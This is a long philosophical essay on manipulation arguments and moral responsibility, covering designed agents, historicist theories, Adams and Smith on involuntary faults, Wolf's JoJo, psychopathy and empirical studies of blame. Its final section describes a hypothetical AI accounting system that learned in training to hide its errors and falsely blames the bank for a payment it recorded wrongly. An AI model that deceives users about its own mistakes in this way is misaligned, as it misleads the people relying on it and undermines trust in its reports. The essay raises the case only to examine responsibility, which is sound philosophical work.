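Mele counts himself among the "reflective agnostics" about premise 1, people who have thought hard about whether it is true and have not made up their minds. John Martin Fischer, in *Zygote Argument Remixed*, tries to show that the premise is false. He imagines an ordinary couple, John and Mary, who conceive Ernie in the usual way but with a specific aim like Diana's. He thinks their aim is completely irrelevant to whether Ernie is responsible for what he does thirty years later.

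Fischer is surely right that the couple do not excuse their son from murder by having him so that he will one day avenge them. Diana, unlike the couple, knows what Ernie will do and could have made someone else instead. This gives her control over his life that they lack over their son's, which is probably why her story disturbs us more. But under her control, Ernie can still understand his reasons and act on them at least as well as he could have as John and Mary's son.

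### Accepting that the designed agent is responsible

In 1985 Robert Kane named two kinds of reply to such arguments. A hard-line reply is that the designed agent is responsible, or at least that nobody has shown otherwise. A soft-line reply is that the designed agent is not responsible, but that ordinary people differ from it in some way that matters.

Michael McKenna defended the hard line in *A hard-line reply to Pereboom's four-case manipulation argument* (2008). He takes Pereboom's cases in reverse and argues that someone undecided about compatibilism should not assume that Plum lacks responsibility in case 4, because that is the question in dispute. If no relevant difference separates the cases, she should not be certain that he lacks it in case 1 either. Pereboom replied that an undecided person can start out neutral about case 4 and still learn from case 1, because the neuroscientists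 make obvious a kind of causation we usually overlook.

McKenna's task is harder in case 1, because very few people are undecided about a man whose brain someone is adjusting by remote control. He does better with Ernie and the designed Mara, who think for themselves. Harry Frankfurt had already drawn this distinction in the 1970s. He thought that a person is unfree if a manipulator keeps altering his mind, but that a manipulator who gives someone a stable character and then leaves him alone may have produced a responsible agent.

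If blaming the designed Mara sounds harsh, perhaps that is because we imagine Ines blaming her. It would be absurd for Ines to reproach Mara for lying, since Ines arranged for her to lie. But Mara's colleagues had no part in this, and she lied to them when she could see why she shouldn't. Plutarch's complaint about the Stoics also still holds. If vices accord with the reason of Zeus, people might be guilty of them, but Zeus would still be in no position to punish anyone.

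### Looking for a difference in the agent's history

Many defenders of the soft line are historicists about responsibility. They think that how an agent acquired its values bears directly on whether it is responsible for acting on them. Frankfurt, by contrast, looked only at how a person's mind is organised when she acts, as Cyr (2018) explains in *Carving a Life from Legacy*.

In an example that 1000-Word Philosophy discusses, manipulators alter the character of a woman called Beth without her consent, and she then decides to skip a camping trip. Most people hesitate to hold her responsible, although she is doing what she now wants to do. Mele suggests that this is because, roughly, a person is not responsible for acting on a value if other people gave it to her by bypassing her capacities for control over her mental life and it is "unsheddable", meaning that she cannot now get rid of it.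 *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* includes the ability to critically assess, endorse and sustain one's values among these capacities. Someone who makes Beth value hard work by installing that value while she is asleep bypasses them, but an advertiser who persuades her to value it does not, because she can think about the advertisement and reject it.

Mele's condition only rules out one kind of past, whereas Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), require the agent to have done something. The way of reasoning that led to the action must be suitably responsive to reasons and must be the agent's own. It is responsive if an agent using it would recognise reasons in an intelligible pattern, including some moral ones, and would in at least some circumstances act on a good reason for doing otherwise.

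Fischer and Ravizza hold that a way of reasoning becomes a person's own when she takes responsibility for it, normally in childhood. She must see that her choices affect what happens, accept that others may fairly praise, blame or resent her for some of them, and base this view of herself on evidence, such as what happens when she breaks a cup and her mother scolds her. Once she has taken responsibility for acting on her ordinary deliberation, whatever she later does by deliberating in that way is hers. Fischer has continued to defend a positive requirement of this kind, most recently against Mele in *Initial Design, Manipulation, and Moral Responsibility* (2021).

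Suppose first that Mara is honest until she is thirty. Then one night Ines's technicians rewire her brain so that she puts her comfort before the truth. The next morning she lies to a client. Mele would excuse her if she cannot shed the new value. Fischer and Ravizza would excuse her because she had taken responsibility for her old way of reasoning, not the new one. Both verdicts seem right, and her case resembles that of the man whose brain tumour turned him cruel. But if she notices after a few months that she has started lying, could stop, and keeps lying because it is convenient, she becomes responsible for failing to revise the trait.

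The Mara whom Ines designed from the beginning does not have this excuse. Ines chose her school and her manager, but Mara thought about what happened there and drew her own conclusions. Before Mara could reason, she had no capacities for Ines to bypass. She reasons as well as anyone, can recognise a moral reason for telling the truth, and learned in the usual way to think of herself as responsible. She and Ernie therefore both satisfy the two historical conditions. A historicist who wants to excuse them must find some other difference between them and ordinary people, and most compatibilists who accept these conditions take the hard line that Ernie is responsible.

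An incompatibilist will object that Ines also arranged for Mara to take responsibility, so Mara's ownership of her reasoning is another result of Ines's plan. Fischer and Ravizza can reply that Mara has good evidence for her view of herself, since her choices do make a difference. But Mara also believes that other people may fairly resent her, and the incompatibilist disputes that the evidence supports this. Fischer and Ravizza's account of ownership therefore gives compatibilists a good way to distinguish between the two Maras whom Ines shaped, but it will not persuade anyone who doubts that either could be responsible.

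A change in Ines's methods would make more difference. Suppose she pays people to conceal every harm that Mara's lies cause, so that Mara goes through her twenties without seeing anyone suffer from them. Mara would still reason well, but from false evidence, so we would have to excuse her in part. We would also have to excuse her if the harm had stayed hidden by luck. She is less to blame in both cases because she was not in a position to know about the harm, whether or not anyone meant her to be ignorant.

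Mara's case also shows that premise 2 is ambiguous. The premise is that her vice came from her use of reason and not from anything her maker gave her. If Ines designed her, the vice came from both, because Ines chose Mara's circumstances for their effect on her reasoning. Premise 3 is as true of the designed Mara as of the ordinary one. So Mara can be at fault, but Ines cannot use that fault to clear herself of blame.

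### Whether the designer's blame reduces the agent's

Blaming Ines more does not seem to leave less blame for Mara. A man who hires a killer is guilty of murder, and so is the killer. If blame were a fixed quantity, like a debt that several people share, the killer could make himself less guilty by persuading more people to join the plot.

*Allocating moral responsibility to multiple agents* (2020) discusses why people hold both parties responsible when one person decides on an act and another carries it out. The decider has the relevant beliefs, desires and intentions. The person who carries out the plan usually knows what she is trying to achieve, thinks about how to do it, and directly causes the outcome. Mara knows nothing of Ines's plan, but she knows that she is deceiving her colleagues.

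We do blame people less when others threaten or pressure them, but the pressure itself explains this. A clerk who hands over the money in a safe at gunpoint has an excuse because he could be killed for refusing, and he would have a similar excuse if he had to abandon the money to escape a fire. To check whether Ines's guilt has a separate effect, we can compare the designed Mara with the ordinary one, who has the same abilities, faces the same pressures and tells the same lies. If blame were a fixed quantity, the ordinary Mara would deserve more of it merely because she had no one to share it with. It is much more plausible that both Maras deserve the same blame, and that Ines is also guilty in the designed Mara's case.

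*Manipulating morality* (Phillips and Shaw, 2015) reports a series of online studies in which people did not always judge this way. In the first, 78 Americans read about hungry industrial workers who raid a village, steal food and kill innocent people. In one version, the workers' government had destroyed food supplies deliberately to provoke the raid, and in the other it had destroyed them by accident. The workers knew nothing about the government's plans in either version. Average agreement that the workers deserved blame was 5.32 when the shortage was accidental and 4.35 when the government had planned it, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations.

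Participants also blamed the government more for the plot, so they may have been dividing a fixed amount of blame between the government and the workers. Phillips and Shaw's second study counts against this. The government plotted in both versions, but the workers attacked the village it intended in one and a different village in the other. The 334 participants blamed the workers slightly less when they attacked the intended village (3.89 versus 4.27), while blame for the government was almost the same in both versions (6.05 and 6.01).

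Two later studies used four different stories. In the larger one, which had 405 people, participants' views about whether the third party had "made" the workers, or their counterparts in the other stories, do it explained why they blamed them less, but their views about how wrongly the third party had acted did not. This is good evidence against the idea that people treat blame as a fixed quantity. It is weaker evidence about what they do instead, because saying that the government made the workers attack is already close to saying that the workers were less to blame.

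The studies do not show that people are right to blame the workers less. In both versions of the first story, the workers were equally hungry and could have spared the villagers equally easily. It is hard to say what difference between the versions, if any, should reduce their blame.

### How people judge designed agents

Manipulation arguments start from the judgement that a manipulated agent is not responsible, so it matters who shares that judgement and why. Sripada asked 240 people about Bill, who hates a woman called Mrs White, thinks clearly about what to do, kills her and has no regrets. Half read that Dr Z, an expert in indoctrination, had taken Bill from an orphanage as an infant and scripted his life so that he would want to kill her. The rest read that another family had adopted Bill at the last minute, and that he came to hate Mrs White by chance. In the first group, 36% agreed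 that Bill had acted of his own free will, compared with 91% in the second.

People were less likely to call Bill free if they thought his upbringing had kept important information from him, or that the killing did not reflect who he was deep down. These two beliefs statistically accounted for 82% of the difference between the groups. Another 120 people then read the Dr Z version with an extra paragraph saying that Bill had learned right from wrong, knew the truth about Mrs White and was under no irresistible impulse. This time 66% said he had acted freely. Sripada concludes that people excuse manipulated agents when they imagine that the manipulation has damaged those agents, which is what compatibilists would expect.

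The 82% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because two of the three questions about Bill's deep self mention Dr Z, and one asks whether Bill killed "only because Dr. Z wanted him to". People who had just read that Dr Z never carried out his plan were bound to disagree. In *Outsourcing the Deep Self*, Björnsson also argues that Sripada's explanation fails, and cites critics who think his statistical method was flawed. The effect of the extra paragraph is better evidence, and Cova got almost the same result in a pilot study with 391 people. In his sample, 65% said the better-informed Bill had acted freely, and 95% said so when nobody had manipulated him. A gap this large means that some people still count Dr Z's plan in Bill's favour, or that one paragraph did not convince them his mind was undamaged.

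Adam Feltz tested Pereboom's four cases in 2013. According to Murray and Lombrozo's *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility* (2017), his participants gave significantly different ratings of freedom, responsibility and blame in all four. They also excused Plum less when a brain tumour replaced the manipulators. Cova reports that once Feltz controlled for the manipulator's intention, people tended to hold manipulated agents responsible. People may, however, be inconsistent in treating the four cases differently.

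Murray and Lombrozo tested which part of manipulation excuses people. In one of their stories, a tourist at the top of a skyscraper drops something into a businessman's coffee. The businessman jumps up and knocks over a table, and another man hits his head and dies. Across seven experiments and six stories, they added features to the behaviour of the first person (here, the tourist) roughly one at a time. The table gives average ratings, from 1 to 7, of the responsibility of the second person (here, the businessman), combining questions about causation, free will, blame and moral responsibility.

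| What changes about the first person | Rating before the change | Rating after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Foresees the second person's action without intending it | 3.92 | 4.20 |
| Intends the action, but not the death | 5.83 | 5.47 |
| Also intends the death, and brings it about by altering the surroundings | 5.44 | 4.87 |
| Brings about the death by bypassing the second person's mind, for example with a drug | 5.42 | 3.63 |

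The ratings in the first row are lower because the second person foresaw the death in those stories but did not intend it. The first person's foresight made no significant difference. Bypassing made by far the biggest difference, which fits Mele's historical condition well. A simpler explanation also fits. The drug makes the businessman desperately want to kill someone, and people may have thought he could hardly resist.

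The effect of intending the death without bypassing anyone's mind is less certain. The stories behind the 4.87 in the third row and the 5.42 in the fourth were written to have the same structure, but different groups of people rated them more than half a point apart. If the higher figure is more accurate, intending the death made almost no difference. The experiments therefore give little reason to expect that people would excuse the designed Mara much, since Ines never bypassed her mind.

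Cova tested stories like Mele's. In his first study, 532 people read about a man who either kills his aunt for an inheritance or gives his inheritance to create a homeless shelter. In some versions, a goddess had created him as a zygote knowing exactly what he would do. 88% of the people who read these versions gave an overall responsibility score above the midpoint. For the killing, the average was 1.90 on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with 2.73 when the goddess had played no part in creating the man. When the goddess could predict the killing with only 95% confidence, the average was 2.23, not significantly different from 1.90.

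In a second study, the man either keeps or returns a wallet containing $500. Of those who read that a goddess with perfect foresight had created him, 78% held him responsible overall. Ratings did not differ significantly from those in stories where the goddess only watched. Cova also compared these answers with those of another 255 people, who had read versions without a goddess. He found a small difference when the man kept the wallet. The average rating was 0.85 if the goddess had made him and 1.25 if there was no goddess.

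So most people did not share the reaction on which Mele's premise 1 depends. They excused the man only slightly, and how much they excused him did not seem to depend on whether earlier causes fixed his action. But Mele's Diana makes Ernie because she wants him to do the act. The goddess in Cova's first study knows that the man will kill his aunt, but the story never says that she wants him to. She is more like a giver who foresees misuse, and Murray and Lombrozo found that foresight alone had no significant effect. People might excuse the man more if they read that she made him in order to have him kill his aunt.

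Other results make it unwise to rely on the majority's view. *Are the folk historicists about moral responsibility?* reports three experiments in which a substantial number of people did not hold agents responsible if the agents had been manipulated in the past. *The Four-Case Argument and the Existential/Universal Effect* found that people judge a manipulated agent less free and responsible if she is the only person manipulated in her universe than if everyone is manipulated in the same way. It is hard to see why this should matter, since manipulating other people too gives her no more control over her own actions. But it could influence how we react to Pereboom's cases, because the neuroscientists in case 1 seem to have singled Plum out, while in case 4 he is in the same position as everyone else.

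Mele doubts that the reactions of untrained people tell us much about such complicated stories, and would rather consult his reflective agnostics. Cova answers that responsibility is not a technical notion reserved for experts, and that some experts, including himself, have never shared the reaction either. Neither a majority of participants nor a panel of philosophers can establish whether Ernie is responsible. But an argument that starts from a reaction gives people who don't have that reaction no reason to accept its conclusion. Incompatibilists could support the premise with a general argument such as Strawson's regress. As Sripada points out, that argument applies equally to people nobody has manipulated, so the manipulation would add nothing.

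## Whether the origin of a vice matters at all

At forty, Mara misleads her colleagues whenever the truth would embarrass her, and sees nothing wrong with it. Perhaps seeing nothing wrong with it is bad enough, whether that attitude began in her twenties, at school or at home. On this view, a vice is blameworthy because it is now a standing way of judging badly, no matter who or what caused it. If so, we can blame Mara without first defending premises 2 and 3.

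### Adams on faults that nobody chose

Robert Adams's *Involuntary Sins* (1985) begins with anger. Most people think that a man who is furious with a friend for no good reason is at fault, even if he keeps his temper. Yet he cannot simply stop being angry, as he can simply sit down. Roughly, something is in our direct voluntary control if we would do it right away when we fully tried to, and not otherwise. Anger, jealousy and contempt usually fail this test, and so do beliefs. Adams concludes that we are to blame for some things that are not voluntary.

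Adams argues that we blame people for attitudes such as anger and contempt, and not only for the conduct they lead to. He gives the case of two people who wrong each other about equally. One behaves badly. The other behaves almost perfectly, but he does so because he wants to be above the first and would hate to lose that position. We don't think he should have neglected his duty, so it is hard to find any choice of his that was wrong. His fault is his self-righteousness, which he may not know he has and could not get rid of just by deciding to.

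Defenders of tracing would look for an earlier choice that made him self-righteous. Adams tests this idea on ingratitude. Suppose you realise that you resent a woman who has made great sacrifices for you, because you hate owing anything. You may have treated her coldly, but only because you were already ungrateful. You also failed to fight your ingratitude, but you didn't know about it, so you are no more to blame than a householder who ignores termites he had no reason to suspect. If you should have known, you probably failed to notice because of another fault you did not choose, which is caring more about your good opinion of yourself than about the truth.

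Galen Strawson also traces each state of mind back to an earlier one without reaching a first choice that could make the agent responsible. He concludes that nobody is ultimately responsible, whereas Adams concludes that responsibility for a state of mind never depended on such a choice. Adams's view also makes Shabo's Greg easier to judge. We don't need to find a time when Greg should have foreseen his indifference to other people, because we blame him for the indifference itself.

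Many people object that this is unfair to someone whose upbringing left her with bad motives and who struggles bravely against them. Adams would give her credit for the struggle and still blame her for the motives. He points out that even the credit depends on something involuntary, her motive for struggling. If a man tries to overcome his contempt for others only because he is curious to see whether he can, he deserves no praise for trying. This is a good reply to anyone who would confine praise and blame to effort. It shows that motives affect what an effort is worth, but not that a person deserves blame for a motive she has had no chance to resist.

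Adams does not blame people for pneumonia or for having no musical talent. He tentatively suggests that we are responsible for a state of mind if it is directed at something and responds to data that are "rich enough" for us to appreciate that thing's moral importance. Hunger and many of a small child's attitudes do not qualify.

Adams applies this standard strictly. The philosopher Alan Donagan had written that a graduate of West Point who does not understand his duty to noncombatants is to blame for his ignorance, but that an officer whom the Hitler Youth had formed since childhood might not be. Adams blames both, because the second officer knows that noncombatants are human beings, and that is evidence enough. If his education also made him a victim, that gives him a special claim to mercy but does not exempt him from blame.

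Adams holds that a state, a university or a club may punish people only for voluntary conduct, though he admits he is not sure why. Reproaching people does not require authority over them; children, for example, may reproach their parents. If Mara had never acted on her dishonesty, she could therefore deserve reproach but not a fine.

### Scanlon and Smith on giving reasons

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon used the idea of "judgment-sensitive" attitudes to explain why we are responsible for some states of mind and not others. An ideally rational person would have an attitude of this kind, such as contempt for a colleague, when she judged that there was enough reason for it, and would lose it when she judged that there was not. A headache does not depend on her judgment in this way.

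Angela Smith developed this idea into a general theory of responsibility. In *Attitudes, Agency, and Responsibility*, she had already denied that responsibility requires choice or voluntary control. On her view, a person is responsible for whatever reflects her own judgements about reasons, because it makes sense to ask her to justify it. Mara can try to defend herself if someone asks why she lied about the accounts, but if someone asks why she is so short, she can only mention causes. Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, calls being responsible in this way answerability and thinks it is the only kind of moral responsibility.

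She applies it to traits as well as to particular attitudes. She thinks it makes little sense to agree that a woman is responsible for her contempt for people who are not white, and for refusing to hire them, and then ask whether the woman is also responsible for her racism. Her racism consists of attitudes like these. Similarly, Mara's dishonesty consists in treating her own embarrassment as a good enough reason to deceive people, and in hardly noticing what her lies do to them.

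In the old argument, Mara's misuse of reason was a past event, the evening when she excused her first lie, and it produced her vice. On Smith's view, the misuse is part of the vice itself and happens again whenever she weighs her comfort against the truth. We can then recognise the misuse without solving Augustine's problem of where the first one came from. But premise 2 was about what produced the vice. Even if the vice consists in bad reasoning, her maker could still have caused her to reason badly.

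David Shoemaker doubts that every attitude that reflects on us depends on a judgement. He imagines a mother who still cares about her son, a serial killer, although she considers him worthless. Smith answers that their shared history gives the mother reasons to care, since a woman who had given her son up at birth and never seen him again would probably not feel the same. Smith admits that examples cannot settle the dispute.

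Mara's dishonesty might raise a similar doubt, because she now lies without thinking. But Smith allows that people can treat something as a reason without being aware of it. For example, a woman with sincere egalitarian opinions may still find herself distrusting someone because of his race. Mara lies when the truth would embarrass her but not when it would make her look good, which suggests that she is making a judgement about her own comfort.

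Smith's theory has more trouble with mental disorders. She says that we stop calling a man a coward when we learn that severe obsessive-compulsive disorder kept him from visiting an injured friend. Yet a fear of contamination also seems to reflect a judgement that something is dangerous. Smith acknowledges the difficulty and hopes to show that such fears are not connected with a person's judgements in the right way. Until someone explains what the right way is, we cannot use her theory to determine how far a person with a damaged mind can still be answerable.

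Scanlon later moved away from the idea that blame demands a justification. In *Moral Dimensions* (2008), he held that to blame someone is to judge that her attitudes have damaged her relations with others, and to change one's own attitudes towards her accordingly. This fits how Mara's colleagues might treat her. If they stopped confiding in her because she lies, learning that Ines had planned her life would give them no reason to start again. But people also stop trusting a dog that has bitten them, without thinking it was at fault. Withdrawing trust is blame only if the other party is capable of owing us better treatment.

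### A Mara with no past

Suppose a machine assembles a forty-year-old Mara this morning, with all her present habits and memories of a life she never led. When a colleague asks about a missing payment, she knows the mistake is hers but sends him to search someone else's records. Her habit of lying did not come from earlier lies, and she had no earlier character for anyone to bypass or replace.

On Smith's view, Mara is already answerable. Her colleague can ask why she deceived him, and an honest reply would be that she preferred wasting his morning to being embarrassed. He has the same reason to resent this as he would if she had a past. He can't blame her for twenty years of deceit that never happened, but having done less wrong doesn't make her character any different.

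Adams's theory gives a less definite answer. He asks whether a state of mind arose in response to rich enough data. When the machine finished, Mara's dishonesty was not a response to anything, unless false memories count as data. By lunchtime she has seen her colleague's worry and remained unmoved, which is a response. It would be strange if she became responsible for her dishonesty during the morning without changing in any way. Adams could avoid this by saying that her response to the evidence she now has is what matters, but then he would have to stop asking how the state arose.

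Mara's lie at ten o'clock seems to be her fault if she could see why she should tell the truth and could have acted on that reason. Her false memories would excuse her somewhat if, for example, she remembered a manager humiliating her for admitting a mistake. She was already dishonest at nine o'clock, and this reflected badly on her, but nobody could fairly have demanded that she be rid of her dishonesty by then. That demand becomes fairer as she ignores chances to change the trait.

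So we can blame Mara for something without knowing that her vice came from an earlier misuse of reason. But this does not excuse her maker. Whoever built the machine gave her the vice directly, so premise 2 is false, and premise 4 does not apply because a vice is not a good gift.

### JoJo and the ability to see what is wrong

In *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility*, Wolf (1987) used the case of JoJo, a dictator's son, against theories on which an agent is responsible for an action if it expresses the agent's deepest values. JoJo does not act against his better judgement when he has people tortured, and on reflection he fully wants to be this sort of person. Wolf thinks that he is still not responsible, because he is not sane. Her definition of sanity, taken from a legal test, is the ability to know what one is doing and whether it is right or wrong.

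Wolf offers this condition in place of the impossible requirement that responsible people create themselves. Nobody chooses their first values, but a sane person can recognize and correct the mistaken ones. Wolf can therefore excuse JoJo without excusing everyone. She also thinks that Nazis, slaveholders and male chauvinists whose societies gave them false values were not fully responsible. That is harder to accept, since some people who grew up in slaveholding families came to see that slavery was wrong, and their neighbours may have had the same ability to see this but not used it.

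In *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility*, Faraci and Shoemaker (2010) similarly argue that although JoJo does not know that cruelty is wrong, it does not follow that he is unable to know it. They had noticed that students resisted Wolf's verdict until their teachers made JoJo's isolation more and more extreme. When the students imagined someone like Saddam Hussein's son Uday, they had no doubt that he was responsible.

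Faraci and Shoemaker then asked students at Bowling Green State University to rate how blameworthy JoJo was, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). Each of three groups of 30 read a different version of the story. When the story did not mention his upbringing, the average was 5.8. When it described him growing up at his father's side, in a country entirely cut off from the world, the average fell to 4.77. In the third version, he also spent a year abroad at twenty-one and saw leaders who respected their subjects. The average was 4.93, which was not significantly different from the second version's.

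JoJo's upbringing therefore reduced blame without removing it, and nobody who read the second version thought him entirely blameless. The third result surprised the researchers, who had expected people to blame him more once he knew of an alternative. Perhaps readers thought a year abroad came too late to change him, which would support Wolf. Or the groups may have been too small to reveal a real difference, as Faraci and Shoemaker acknowledge.

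Adams would probably judge JoJo as he judges the officer. JoJo can hear his victims scream and knows that they are people. Wolf could answer that a colour-blind driver also has the traffic light in front of him. Adams's standard concerns the data a person has and does not deal adequately with whether she can take them in.

But the driver who cannot tell red from green shows no disrespect for anyone. JoJo means to hurt people, and he judges that their suffering doesn't count against it. His victims can reasonably see contempt in that, whether or not he could have learned better. It is less reasonable for them to expect him to recognise a reason that his upbringing has left him unable to see.

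### Robert Harris

Real upbringings are rarely as sealed off as JoJo's. In 1978 Robert Harris murdered two sixteen-year-old boys in San Diego to use their car in a bank robbery, and then ate what was left of their hamburgers. His father had beaten him and his mother had rejected him. At fourteen he went to a federal youth prison, where other inmates raped him. California executed him in 1992.

Gary Watson uses the case to examine the theory of Peter Strawson, Galen Strawson's father, in *La responsabilité et les limites du mal* (2012), a French translation of an essay he first published in 1987. In "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), Peter Strawson argued that holding people responsible consists in being ready to respond to them with attitudes such as resentment, gratitude and indignation. He held that these attitudes express a demand for reasonable goodwill and need no theory of free will to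 justify them. Watson likewise holds that blaming someone is more than recording a fault.

Peter Strawson recognised two grounds for withdrawing resentment. An excuse shows that the person did not ignore our demand for goodwill, as when someone treads on your foot because he was pushed. An exemption shows that we should not make that demand of this person, either at all or for now. Small children, psychotic people and those Strawson called "moral idiots" can be cruel or hostile and still be exempt. We then tend to see them as people to manage, treat or train, which Strawson called the objective attitude.

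Watson objects that this leaves exemptions unexplained, since these people often show ill will. He suggests that blame is a form of moral address, and that we cannot sensibly make a moral demand of someone who is unable to understand it. But the worst people seem the least able to understand it, so extreme evil might excuse the people who have it. Michael McKenna defended Peter Strawson against this charge in *The limits of evil and the role of moral address* (1998). It seems possible to understand a moral demand perfectly well and despise it. If Harris understood that his victims wanted to live and that others would condemn him for killing them, his scorn for that condemnation does not show that nobody could sensibly make a moral demand of him.

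Harris's history affects us even if he understood all this. We feel both outrage at the man and pity for the boy he was, and Watson thinks that neither feeling cancels the other. Benedict Smith's *Reasons, Responsibility, and Fiction* describes a similar conflict between our immediate horror at the murders and the judgements we may reach when we think about Harris's miserable life. His history makes his cruelty look like an intelligible reaction to what others did to him. It also suggests that we might have become just as vile in his place.

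That thought may make us less confident about condemning him, but it does not show that he was innocent. We can pity Harris because people wronged him as a child and still blame him for wronging two boys as an adult. A judge can consistently blame him and count the wrongs done to him in favour of a milder sentence, which is close to what Adams says about mercy.

### What each side may keep

Watson's later distinction between attributability and accountability helps show what Adams and Wolf each get right. JoJo's cruelty is attributable to him because it expresses his values, and it reflects badly on him however he acquired it. But if accountability requires that he had a fair chance to meet our demands, his upbringing may make him much less accountable. The origin of his vice then matters indirectly, through its effect on his abilities and opportunities.

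Levy calls people like Adams and Smith attributionists, and contrasts them with volitionists, who think responsibility depends on choice or control. He objects that attributionists explain when a person is bad but not when she deserves blame. Neither Adams nor Smith would agree that their views cover only badness. Adams thinks the officer from the Hitler Youth deserves reproach, and Smith thinks calling someone a coward or a racist already implies that she has to answer for it.

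Smith argues against dividing responsibility into kinds, using a married couple from Shoemaker's article. Every year George gives Martha carnations, her least favourite flowers, and misses her hints about what she would like. In a second story, he has several affairs. Shoemaker thinks George is merely answerable in the first story but accountable in the second. Smith replies that George bears the same kind of responsibility for a minor failing as for a serious one, since nothing about him would change if Martha finally lost her temper over the carnations.

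This is a good objection to separating the two kinds of responsibility by how angry people get. It does not settle the question about JoJo, because George could easily have bought roses. The distinction is most useful when someone's bad attitudes are plainly his own but we doubt that he could have had better ones. We can then still call the attitudes vicious, warn others about them and tell the person what he has done. Resenting him for not having changed, or punishing him because he deserves it, requires a further reason to think he could have done better.

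### Psychopathy

Psychopathy may be a real example of an inability to grasp moral reasons. Clinicians usually diagnose it with psychologist Robert Hare's checklist, which covers callousness, manipulation, lack of remorse, and impulsive and antisocial behaviour. Psychopaths often know what the law forbids and can plan how to avoid getting caught, but there is dispute about whether they understand why hurting people is wrong.

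The psychologist James Blair tested this in *A Cognitive Developmental Approach to Morality* (1995). He asked ten psychopaths and ten other patients in British secure hospitals about moral offences, such as hitting someone, and breaches of convention, such as talking in class. Most people think hitting would be wrong even if no rule forbade it, but talking in class would be acceptable if there were no rule against it. The psychopaths did not draw this distinction. They tended to treat breaches of convention as moral offences, perhaps because they wanted to convince the staff that they had reformed.

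In *Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs?* (2012), Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl tried to remove the incentive to condemn everything by telling 109 prisoners that half of the acts on a list were morally wrong and asking them to say which. Overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners did, although some groups of psychopathic traits were related to worse performance. This weakens the claim that psychopaths cannot tell moral rules from conventional ones. But a person can know which acts others consider wrong without seeing any reason to avoid them, just as an atheist can know which foods a religion forbids.

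Philosophers disagree about what follows if psychopaths lack this further understanding. Levy has argued that they are then not to blame for moral wrongs, because they can see those wrongs only as breaches of convention. Scanlon thinks that a ruthless person who cannot see the force of other people's interests is still open to moral criticism, because such a person can weigh reasons in general and judges that other people's lives don't count.

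Scanlon's view explains why a psychopath's victim would feel despised as well as injured. But if the psychopath has never been able to see her interests as reasons, it is less clear that he has judged them. He may be like a man deaf from birth, who does not hold a low opinion of Mozart. If he has some grasp of why her pain matters and disregards it, he is much more like Mara. Psychopathy comes in degrees, so whether psychopaths judge their victims' interests may vary from one to another.

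### How life histories and biology affect blame

The psychologists Michael Gill and Stephanie Cerce studied how people respond to histories like Harris's. In *He Never Willed to Have the Will He Has* (2017), they reported six experiments with "historicist narratives", stories of how a wrongdoer came to be the sort of person he is. Readers who received such a story blamed him less. They thought that he had less control over how his character formed, but not that he had less freedom to choose when he acted.

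If this explanation is right, many people excuse a wrongdoer somewhat because he did not make himself, even when they think he could control what he did. They therefore care about something close to what Galen Strawson's regress calls into question. The stories reduced blame but did not eliminate it, so it doesn't follow that these people think nobody deserves blame. The explanation is also less well supported than the difference in blame itself, because it relies on a statistical link between two of the readers' judgements, and a story about a brutal childhood can also arouse sympathy.

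In *How Much Blame Does He Truly Deserve?* (2018), Gill and Nick Ungson found that life histories made people less certain how much blame a wrongdoer deserved, so their judgements were more easily swayed by what they were motivated to believe. The same story might therefore soften one reader's judgement and have little effect on another's. Independent replications would be valuable, because Gill took part in both sets of studies.

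Judges may be more practised at weighing such information. In *The Double-Edged Sword* (2012), Lisa Aspinwall, Teneille Brown and James Tabery gave 181 American state trial judges a hypothetical case about a violent offender whom an expert had diagnosed as a psychopath. Half the judges also read expert testimony about a genetic and neurological cause of his condition. Those judges gave an average sentence of 12.83 years, compared with 13.93 years from the others. They were also more likely to list at least one mitigating factor (47.8% against 29.7%).

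The sentences differed by about 8%, and most judges in both groups still listed aggravating factors. A biological explanation may make an offender seem less blameworthy but more likely to offend again. The experiment also doesn't show that judges care where a vice came from. Testimony about an abnormal brain suggests that the man cannot control himself or understand what he does, and either would be a reason for leniency whatever caused his condition.

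*Neurogenetic Evidence in the Courtroom* (2015), by Johannes Fuss, Harald Dressing and Peer Briken, did not find the same effect on sentences in a later trial with 372 German judges. Biological evidence led the judges to rate the offender as less legally responsible and made them more likely to commit him to a secure psychiatric hospital, but it did not change the average prison term. German law gives judges the option of commitment in a way the American experiment did not, so the two results are hard to compare directly. But commitment can last longer than a prison sentence, so an offender considered less responsible may lose more of his freedom.

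## Artificial agents: design, training and their own conduct

Suppose Mara's firm replaces her with an AI system that keeps the accounts and answers questions about them. During training, the system learned to hide its errors. When a colleague asks about a payment it recorded wrongly, it tells him the bank must be at fault. Unlike Mara, the system has makers who built it to do this job, so it is natural to blame them for whatever it does badly.

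Philosophers disagree about whether any present AI system reasons, and about whether one could be responsible for anything. Véliz (2021) argues in *Moral zombies* that algorithms are not moral agents, because they feel nothing and so lack the understanding that morality requires. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* also reserves moral agency for beings that understand norms and can answer for what they do. Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, think that some current or near-future systems can be blameworthy, but only in the attributability sense. The arguments below are therefore conditional. If the accounts system could weigh reasons well or badly, would being designed excuse it?

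### Engineered values

People who doubt that robots can be responsible usually name something robots lack, such as consciousness or emotion. Engineers can reply that they will build it into future robots. In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, Hakli and Mäkelä (2019) argue that even a robot with every capacity of a moral agent would not be responsible, because of how it came to have its values. Adding capacities would therefore not answer their objection.

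Hakli and Mäkelä had already set out the argument in 2016, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, which relies on Mele's view that autonomy depends on history. Mele describes a philosopher, Beth, who has many interests outside her work. Her dean wants her to be as industrious as her colleague Ann, and secretly hires brainwashers to give her Ann's values. Afterwards the two women think alike, and each approves of her own way of life on reflection, but Mele counts only Ann as autonomous. Hakli and Mäkelä think a robot's history is more like Beth's than Ann's.

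1. An agent is not autonomous with respect to a value if it cannot get rid of the value and did not arrange this itself.
2. A robot needs some basic goal from its makers, because without one it would do nothing, and would not even learn.
3. The robot cannot get rid of this goal, which guides everything it learns later.
4. So the robot is not responsible for actions rooted in the goal.

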